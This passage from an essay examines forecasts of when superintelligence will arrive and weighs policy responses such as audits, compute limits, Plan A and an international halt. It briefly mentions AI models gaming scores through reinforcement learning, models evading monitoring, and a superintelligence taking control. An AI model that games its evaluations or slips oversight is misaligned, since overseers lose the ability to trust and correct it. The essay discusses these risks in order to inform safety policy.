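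The objection is correct, but faster growth in computation still matters if superintelligence needs only more computation. In that case it brings every possible date closer, even though the range of dates stays wide. Faster growth makes no difference if superintelligence requires a new idea that computation cannot help to find.

### No fire alarm

In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that people should not wait for a clear sign that AGI is near, because there will be plenty of evidence but never a sign that everybody accepts. He compared such a sign to a fire alarm. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Three quarters of the students responded when they were alone, but only 10% did when they sat with two actors who ignored the smoke. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but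 an alarm lets people leave without worrying that they look foolish.

He thought scientists judge how far away an invention is by how hard the problem feels with the tools they have. Wilbur Wright and Fermi knew as much about their subjects as anyone. Yet two years before he flew, Wilbur thought flight was fifty years away, and Fermi gave a chain reaction only a 10% chance less than four years before he produced one. Most scientists are further from the leading work, so they are even less likely to see a breakthrough coming.

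Even impressive results may not settle how hard superintelligence will be to build, because the first hard-looking tasks that machines master tend to be those whose difficulty people had overestimated. When a computer won at chess, people learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that chess requires less general intelligence than they had thought.

Yudkowsky once questioned a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked for the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, they tentatively named a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them and a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences where it takes common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. The best score was then 50% to 60%, and within months a new result reached about 70%. The researchers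 had sounded much surer of their forecasts for the next few decades than of what AI could not do in the next two years.

Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason not to rely on experts who say AGI is far away. But the Wright and Fermi examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose an invention has a 2% chance of arriving in any given year. The average wait is then fifty years, and it stays that long until the invention arrives. Someone who says "fifty years" shortly before a breakthrough may therefore have the right odds, although they should add that there is a 4% chance of it arriving within two years.

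Fermi also changed his mind within months, once experiments had shown that fission releases enough neutrons. From then on, the physicists involved had more than three years' warning of the first reactor and more than six of the first bomb. The public had almost none because the work was secret. Experts at the front of a field can also be too optimistic. The people closest to fusion thought it was about twenty years away when it was more than seventy.

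Yudkowsky's prediction has partly held up, because AI researchers still disagreed in late 2026 about whether AGI was decades away or already here. But leaders of AI companies now say openly that it may be only a few years away, and Yudkowsky had expected people to feel comfortable saying so only when AGI was very near. Either he overestimated people's fear of looking foolish or AGI is close, and we can't tell which from the change in what people say.

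Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares separate easy calls from hard calls on the website If Anyone Builds It. Predicting that a technology is coming and will matter can be an easy call, but predicting exactly when it will arrive is a hard one. In 1939 Szilard could warn the US government about nuclear weapons, but he could not have told it that the first would be ready to test in six years.

The distinction is useful, but it is clearer in hindsight which calls were easy. Szilard had nearly given up on the chain reaction at the end of 1938. Fusion power looked like an easy call in the 1950s, but nobody has built a fusion power plant yet.

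Some forecasts are moderately hard, but easier than naming a date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* rates several signals by how consistent and independent they are. It gives trends in computing power a high rating, the continued benefit of larger models a medium one, and specific dates for AGI a low one.

### Famous forecasts and ordinary ones

People remember the forecasts about flight and the bomb because experts were so wrong. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* finds that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on such anecdotes. Writers list a few old forecasts that came true or a few that failed badly, depending on whether they think long-range forecasting works.

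It is easy to make prediction look foolish by picking the failures from almost any set of forecasts. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) checked 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the year 2020. Assessors found 66 at least half right and 15 mostly or entirely wrong. Someone could write a convincing essay against prediction using only four of those 15.

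Lists of inventions have the same problem. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* draws general lessons from past inventions, but a reader objected that many of its examples came from a search for sudden jumps, so the essay left out important technologies that had developed gradually.

Researchers can avoid much of this bias by checking every usable forecast in a set of documents:

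- Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed 100 innovations that a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely by the end of the century.
- Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, checked about 300 forecasts. They counted one as successful if the error was no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date.
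- Kott and Perconti took their forecasts from five sources, including a novel, and had ten senior US Army scientists judge them.

| Study | Time ahead | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Albright | Up to 33 years | Under 50% overall, about 80% for computers and communications |
| Fye and colleagues | 1 to 10 years | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 years or more | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 20 to 30 years | 76% overall, 87% for information technologies, 65% for physical ones |

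The gap between 14% and 76% comes at least partly from the scoring. Under Fye and colleagues' rule, a forecast made in 1995 for 2020 is correct only if the event happens within seven and a half years of 2020. Kott and Perconti counted a technology that arrived at any time up to 2020, even as a tested prototype, and gave partial credit. They also removed the forecasters' caveats and did not count important technologies that nobody had predicted. Their 76% therefore shows that forecasters can often name technologies that will exist, but it is little evidence that they can predict when.

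This fits another finding by Fye and colleagues, that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while methods based on numerical data were best at predicting when. Most of the disagreement about superintelligence is about when it will be built, which is the kind of question on which expert opinion does worse.

If forecasts of AGI were as accurate as the long-range forecasts in that study, someone who predicted it for 2050 would have about a one-in-seven chance of being right to within seven years. AGI forecasts may be even less accurate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a study of 95 predictions about AI, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier failed predictions.

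Information technologies are a more encouraging comparison. Albright attributes the success of the computer forecasts to steady trends in cost and performance that were already visible in 1967. AI has such trends too. But many of the successful military forecasts concerned better sensors, communications and guidance, which engineers could achieve by improving existing technology. None of these studies separately measured how well people forecast inventions that needed a breakthrough.

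Researchers have not learned much more from larger samples. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a 2012 study for the US Defense Department that checked 1,055 forecasts. Forecasts based on trends again beat those based on opinion, and short-range forecasts beat long-range ones. The study's researchers could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would be accurate.

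Open Philanthropy then paid for a study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), which checked 435 forecasts made at least ten years ahead, on subjects from energy to population. Trend analysis did better than expert opinion, and forecasts for more than 20 years ahead were no less accurate than those for 10. But the study treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. For example, it marked a 1975 forecast of the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985 as wrong because the stations already had them in 1972. Open Philanthropy found several such problems and advised against drawing major conclusions from the results.

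Open Philanthropy considers the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on political and economic forecasts more rigorous. The experts he studied gave probabilities that were off by about 15 percentage points for the next year or two, and by about 16 for longer periods, mostly three to five years. People often cite the work as evidence that experts' accuracy falls towards chance after five years, but it had too few results from ten years ahead to show what happens beyond five.

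Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, and so did Mullins. The record of past technology forecasts therefore gives no general reason to move a forecast earlier or later. The case for moving AI forecasts earlier has to come from AI's own record since 2021, which is much shorter.

### How often progress jumps

If abilities usually improve in small steps, forecasters have a good chance of seeing superintelligence approach. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020) looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. It measured each jump by how many years it put a technology ahead of the earlier trend. For example, if a machine's performance had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it would have made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

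AI Impacts examined 38 trends, from the length of bridges to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twenty had a jump equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and 15 had one equal to at least a hundred years. Some of the earlier data were too irregular to show a clear break, so only 12 trends, or 32%, clearly had a jump of a century or more.

AI Impacts deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so 32% is roughly an upper limit. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found big jumps in 12 of a separate sample of 50 technologies, or 24%. If only a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, as the paper supposes, the share is 8%.

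The chance of a jump in any one year is much lower. The trends averaged about one large, clear jump per thousand years. At that rate, AI would have roughly a 1% chance of one over the next decade. That is probably too low, because a year of AI research now involves far more work than a typical year in the history of bridges. Large, clear jumps made up 1.4% of new measurements.

Whether progress looks sudden also depends on what researchers measure. Nuclear weapons brought a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate in energy released per kilogram of explosive, but not clearly a jump in energy per dollar. Aircraft speed records contain only one jump of more than ten years, in 1956, but they begin in 1903, so they cannot show how sudden the first flight was. Superintelligence could similarly look gradual on one measure and sudden on another.

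AI's own history contains some smooth trends. Between 1984 and 2018, the rating of the best chess program never jumped by as much as ten years of progress at the previous rate. Accuracy on ImageNet made no jump of that size in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won the competition, although AI Impacts had only two earlier years of results to compare it with.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind plan by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), assumes that AI's general abilities will not leap ahead while computing power and research effort grow gradually. These examples give that assumption some support. Progress could still be fast under this assumption. If AI's help with research made effort and computing power grow very quickly, people would have very little time to react, even though a graph of ability against computing power would show no jump.

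## What uncertainty about the difficulty implies for policy

Governments and companies have to decide now how to prepare for superintelligence. Among people who agree that nobody knows how hard it will be to build, some think this uncertainty is a reason to prepare for an early arrival, and others think it is a reason not to impose restrictions.

### A newspaper reader in 1933

The journalist Tom Chivers thinks that anyone who is very uncertain whether a technology could destroy the world should be a bit scared. In UnHerd in June 2025, he asked readers to imagine being an educated person in the early 1930s. Frederick Soddy had argued that atoms held enough energy to power cities or blow them up, while Rutherford had dismissed atomic power as moonshine. A person without training in physics could not tell who was right, and could find an eminent scientist to support either view, so Chivers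 thinks that person should have been very uncertain.

He sees the same situation in AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers often called the godfathers of AI, warn that it could kill everyone. The third, Yann LeCun, calls the idea "preposterously ridiculous".

This is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it doesn't show how likely the danger is or what to do about it. The likelihood depends on the experts' reasons, since their disagreement alone is compatible with odds of 50% or 2%. A frightened government in 1933 would probably have restricted particle accelerators, which used far more energy than they released, or beryllium, Szilard's first candidate for a chain reaction. Giving Szilard the £2,000 he wanted for testing every element would have done more to reduce the uncertainty, but discovering fission earlier might also have given Germany more time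 to build a bomb.

Chivers's proposals are modest. He is closer to Dario Amodei, who wanted a law requiring big AI companies to disclose how they test their models, than to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2023 called for an indefinite moratorium on training large models, with air strikes on data centres that broke the rules.

### From "nobody knows" to "it'll be fine"

Scott Alexander names the opposite reaction in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, which describes people who conclude that nothing bad will happen because the future of AI is completely uncertain. He says people reasoned this way about AI timelines for years, although someone who has no idea when something will happen cannot rule out that it will happen soon.

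Alexander was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do. Cowen called human extinction from AI a distant possibility, like every other future that people might imagine, and wanted society to "take the plunge".

To test this argument, Alexander imagines that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, but few people would find that reassuring. He then considers three ways to repair Cowen's argument:

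- Perhaps extinction is unlikely because none of about a hundred major inventions since the start of farming has caused it. But Alexander counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent species replaced one of our ancestors. Depending on the reference class, the danger looks close to 0% or close to 100%.
- Perhaps extinction is unlikely because it is only one of many possible outcomes. But the aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders, and inventing more harmless stories about them does not make an attack less likely.
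- Perhaps people should ignore a danger until someone proves it. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

Alexander is right about the fallacy, but his rule for total ignorance also fails. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. A person who knows nothing about when superintelligence will arrive cannot give 50% to each of the 2030s, 2040s and 2050s, because the total would be 150%.

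"Nobody knows, so we must stop" would be an equally bad argument. Cowen has a point that radical changes have unpredictable effects, and a ban on advanced AI would also be a radical change.

### Probabilities that nobody can check

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, think governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. They made this argument in 2024 and reposted it on AI as Normal Technology in 2026, with a new preface, under the title *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the LEAP panel.

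They know of only three ways for a forecaster to justify a probability to a sceptic:

1. **Past cases.** An insurer estimates the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers. Estimates might differ by 20% depending on the records used, which is good enough for insurance. Extinction from AI has no comparable record.
2. **A theory.** In one story, Sherlock Holmes can calculate his exact chance of catching a thief because he knows that a jewel is in one of six busts. Astronomers can similarly estimate the risk from asteroids, partly because they understand how objects move in space. Nobody has such a theory of AI.
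3. **Personal judgement.** This is all that remains for AI, and forecasters' judgements often differ by orders of magnitude.

Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that a democratic state cannot legitimately limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For example, a ban on publishing the parameters of powerful models would hurt everyone who uses such models, so a government would need to give them a better reason than an uncertain forecast.

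Arrival dates for superintelligence are also hard to forecast. Flight, the atomic bomb and fusion are poor reference classes because they suggest anything from a few years to more than seventy. The lack of a reliable probability doesn't justify a government leaving companies alone, because letting them build superintelligence exposes people to a risk they can reasonably reject.

In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage. They call many of these measures "no regret" policies, because these would help however AI develops. Examples include early warning systems, more technical expertise in government, and legal protection for whistleblowers. They also favour some measures that might make a superintelligence harder to control, such as releasing open models, but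 say that governments should be ready to change course.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, May 2026) mostly opposes nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. It points out that nuclear nonproliferation relied on a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium, whereas the main techniques of AI are widely known. It also estimates that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. Restrictions would therefore delay access by a few months, and governments would have to keep tightening them.

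Resilience suits the risks that the 2026 essay discusses, such as cyberattacks and engineered viruses, because society can often recover from them and improve its defences. It would help much less against a superintelligence that takes control, because people might get no chance to recover.

### The AI Futures Project's reply

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which a powerful AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, a "speculative" risk, because research might show that the true risk is zero. Their example of a speculative risk is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. They say nuclear war is different, because more observation is unlikely to settle whether it will happen.

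The AI Futures Project replied that this distinction is wrong because forecasts of nuclear war are also personal judgements. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters once differed by a factor of ten on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. Nobody has a precise model of how AI affects social trust either, but Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to worry about that effect.

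The reply also cites an article Cowen wrote on 3 March 2020 about two camps, one that extrapolated the rapid growth of coronavirus cases and another that expected the world to go on much as usual. Expecting things to go on as usual is often reliable, but it failed badly that spring. The AI Futures Project concedes that other scares came to nothing, such as the one about Halley's Comet in 1910. It says it asks only that people who are uncertain not act as if they were sure they are safe.

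The AI Futures Project is right that the two kinds of risk differ only in degree. But this doesn't make the probabilities for AI more reliable, and nuclear forecasts differ tenfold, so they give little reason to trust such probabilities.

The two sides agree on more than their essays suggest. The AI Futures Project calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies" because both sides want transparency rules, AI incident reporting, whistleblower protections and international cooperation. They disagree mainly about measures that would have large downsides if they turned out to be unnecessary.

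### When waiting is a mistake

Suppose that safeguards take five years to build and that there is a 20% chance of superintelligence within five years. A government that waits for certainty will be too late in at least one case in five, because in those cases less than five years remain even now. It will also be too late whenever superintelligence arrives later but the clear warning comes less than five years before. Suppose this adds another 40%:

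| Arrival of superintelligence | Chance | Start now | Wait for certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within five years | 20% | Too late | Too late |
| Later, after less than five years' clear warning | 40% | Ready | Too late |
| Later, after a longer warning, or never | 40% | Ready or not needed | Ready or not needed |

Waiting fails in 60% of cases and starting now fails in 20%. Starting now changes the outcome only in the middle row, which covers 40% of cases. In the earliest cases, starting now helps only if unfinished safeguards are useful or somebody slows development.

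Starting now is worthwhile if its extra cost is less than the expected gain, which is the chance that it makes a difference multiplied by the harm the safeguards would avoid. The sums here are invented:

| Case | Extra cost of starting now | Harm avoided | Chance that starting now makes a difference | Expected gain | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap safeguards | $10 billion | $1 trillion | 40% | $400 billion | Start |
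| Cheap safeguards, small harm | $10 billion | $20 billion | 40% | $8 billion | Wait |
| Cheap safeguards, long warning almost certain | $10 billion | $1 trillion | 0.5% | $5 billion | Wait |
| Expensive safeguards | $500 billion | $1 trillion | 40% | $400 billion | Wait |
| Expensive safeguards, greater harm | $500 billion | $10 trillion | 40% | $4 trillion | Start |

If the $10 billion programme has a 40% chance of making a difference, it is worthwhile when the harm it could avoid is more than $25 billion. An official who estimates that harm at $1 trillion could be overestimating it by a factor of 39 and still be right to fund the programme. With the same chance of making a difference, the $500 billion programme is worthwhile only if it could avoid at least $1.25 trillion of harm, so a fairly small error in the official's estimate could reverse the advice. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts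 about the numbers therefore matter much more for expensive policies than for cheap ones.

The method fails when the possible harm is extinction. Toby Ord points out that a 1% chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. Even a one-in-a-million chance would amount to about 8,000, which could justify considerable spending. Nobody can tell whether the true probability is closer to one in a hundred or one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor add that some restrictions might increase the danger, in which case they would be mistakes even if they cost nothing.

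### Policies for an easy problem and a hard one

Officials can also compare policies without choosing a probability, by asking how each would turn out if superintelligence were easy to build and if it were hard:

| Policy | If superintelligence is easy and near | If it is hard and far off |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement and outside evaluation | Gives some warning but stops nothing | Costs little and improves forecasts |
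| Limits triggered by evidence | Slow development in time, if they rely on the right measure | Cost little until AI reaches them |
| Capacity to pause | Buys time, if it is ready | Pays for inspectors and equipment that may go unused for decades |
| Immediate halt | Buys the most time, if governments can enforce it | Gives up decades of benefits and may collapse before it is needed |

The policies that have the smallest downsides if superintelligence is hard to build also help least if it is easy. Measuring AI progress, for example, is worthwhile in both cases, but it would not be enough if superintelligence arrived in two years.

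### Auditors by the end of December

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, mostly concerns measurement and evaluation. The administration uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the accord covers existing systems. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it has four layers:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use.
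2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. A committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The accord is voluntary and names no common auditor or testing method. The president called the approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

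CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the deadlines the White House announced on 3 December. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and their board committees aim to have met to review compliance.

These steps are modest enough to make sense under almost any forecast, and we can soon check whether the deadlines have been met. But the companies will hire their own auditors, who will mainly check whether safety controls work. A government that wants warning of superintelligence also needs to know how much AI is speeding up AI research. METR's assessment of Anthropic showed that outsiders can investigate this, though Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

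*Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, recommends that governments build up their ability to regulate but not impose heavy rules yet. It calls for reporting requirements, government testing of new models, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost. Institutions take a long time to build, so a government that waits until the risks are clear may run out of time, as in the example of the five-year safeguards. Winter and Bullock go too far when they say that virtually anything that slightly improves the odds is worth its cost, because taken literally, that could also justify the sweeping restrictions they oppose.

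### Limits that need a yardstick

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods improve. The first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

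Such limits don't depend on a forecast date. If superintelligence turns out to be hard to build, AI will reach them late, and they will impose little burden until then. But companies need to agree on what to measure. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, alongside other tests.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A model that always gives the correct token a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports that the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest models. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to about 2.2.

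Pachocki admits that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which level, so a company that agreed to stop at 0.75, for example, would not know what a model at that level could do. Mint's *Explained* lists other problems that Pachocki acknowledges: companies test on different data, nobody knows the lowest possible score, and step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without improving their perplexity.

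Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, took up the problem of reasoning in his reply on 4 December. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives his comparison of log-perplexity with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capabilities index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
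| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. The difference comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward its successes. Kaplan warns that a limit on perplexity alone would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach models to get high scores in ways their developers did not intend. Companies could also game the measure.

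Kaplan would combine tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, data on how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors stationed at AI companies. He also suggests that companies wait a while before using a new model to build its successor.

His objection to using perplexity as the only measure is convincing, but it is weaker against OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity alongside other tests. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi agrees that perplexity misses at least half the picture but finds it highly useful. A combination of measures would be harder to game, though companies would still have to choose each threshold without knowing how close it is to superintelligence.

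### Plan A and the capacity to pause

In the example, starting now still fails in the 20% of cases where superintelligence arrives within five years. If those arrivals are spread evenly over the five years, a two-year pause would push those in the last two years past the five-year mark, cutting the chance of being too late from 20% to 12%. But governments can pause only if they can check that their rivals are pausing too, and setting up those checks also takes time.

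In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a plan to delay superintelligence. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the project believes people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. The project's *AI 2040* presents this plan, called Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it to 2040.

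Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the agreement in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that each side could inspect. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. The planners think they could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

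That last estimate depends on how hard superintelligence is to build. If a secret project's algorithms improved threefold a year, the rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate, then after about four years its 1.5% of the chips could do the work of all of today's chips. The project would need a decade only if its research went more slowly or superintelligence required far more computation than today's chips provide.

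Plan A also treats going too slowly as a risk. Arms control agreements often collapse. The New START treaty on nuclear weapons expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted about two years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a university might eventually be able to train a dangerous system. Plan A therefore aims to make AI safe within a decade or two, while the agreement still holds.

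### An immediate halt

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), propose stopping sooner, for decades if necessary. They regard even a 10% chance of extinction as unacceptable, because regulators in fields such as nuclear power impose strict rules for much smaller risks. Their agreement, which the United States and China would lead, has these main rules:

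- It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring.
- Any group of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, must be in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- It bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify.

Scher and colleagues propose a ban that would let people keep using existing AI but would cover new training runs on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation makes a system dangerous.

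The ban on research is essential to the plan. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP would be as good in a little over four years as a run of 10^26 FLOP is today. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP.

A halt to development is easiest to enforce if superintelligence needs enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. If it needs only a few hundred chips and a clever idea, it may be built soon, but inspectors are much less likely to find the people building it. A halt is therefore most useful if superintelligence is near but still needs huge amounts of computation.

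Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed agreement would give up useful AI, cost industry money, end America's lead and carry some risk of authoritarian control. They think the agreement would be harder to enforce later, because chips would be more widespread and AI might already be speeding up its own development. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, it would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

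### Acting too early

Early rules can prevent benefits that nobody has foreseen. In the 1990s the US government restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Officials feared criminals would use the software to hide messages. Narayanan and Kapoor recall in an essay for the Knight Institute that court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back these restrictions, and that online shopping and banking came to depend on encryption. If superintelligence turns out to be as hard to build as fusion power, strict rules on AI research could prevent benefits like these for seventy years.

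Acting early can also make the danger worse. Ord supports a moratorium on superintelligence that would last until society decided to lift it. But he warns that it could provoke a political backlash, or leave many developers just below the limit with growing stocks of chips, ready to race as soon as it ended.

Genewein and colleagues report trends that suggest how large such a stock could become. If spending on chips stayed level during a five-year moratorium, the same yearly budget would buy about eight times as much computation at the end as at the start. If spending kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the final year's budget would buy about 740 times as much. A developer could then jump far beyond the old limit in a single training run, without first building the weaker systems that might have revealed problems. Ord suggests that governments could avoid this by also restricting the few companies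 that make essential chipmaking equipment.

He also thinks a moratorium could become easier to keep over time, as people got used to it and investors stopped betting on superintelligence. Nobody can predict which would happen, but investors are more likely to lose interest if they expect the moratorium to last.

### Policy changes the date

How long superintelligence takes also depends on people's decisions, and some companies have already chosen to delay training. OpenAI says it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety. Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Governments could cause much longer delays, or speed up the work by funding it, as the United States did with the atomic bomb.

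Forecasts are harder to judge afterwards because policy can change when superintelligence arrives. Suppose governments adopt Plan A and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Someone who had predicted 2030 would seem to have been ten years too early, even if companies could have built it in 2030. If a warning persuades people to slow down, the date it gave can turn out wrong. A forecast can also help make itself true, as when the German army's doubts that a bomb could be built during the war helped prevent one from being built.

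A single median date for superintelligence mixes a judgement about how hard it is to build with a guess about what governments will do. An official deciding whether to slow development needs the two separately, because the official's own decision is part of what the forecaster is guessing. Forecasters can reduce this problem by giving separate dates for different policies, as the AI Futures Project does in *AI 2040*.
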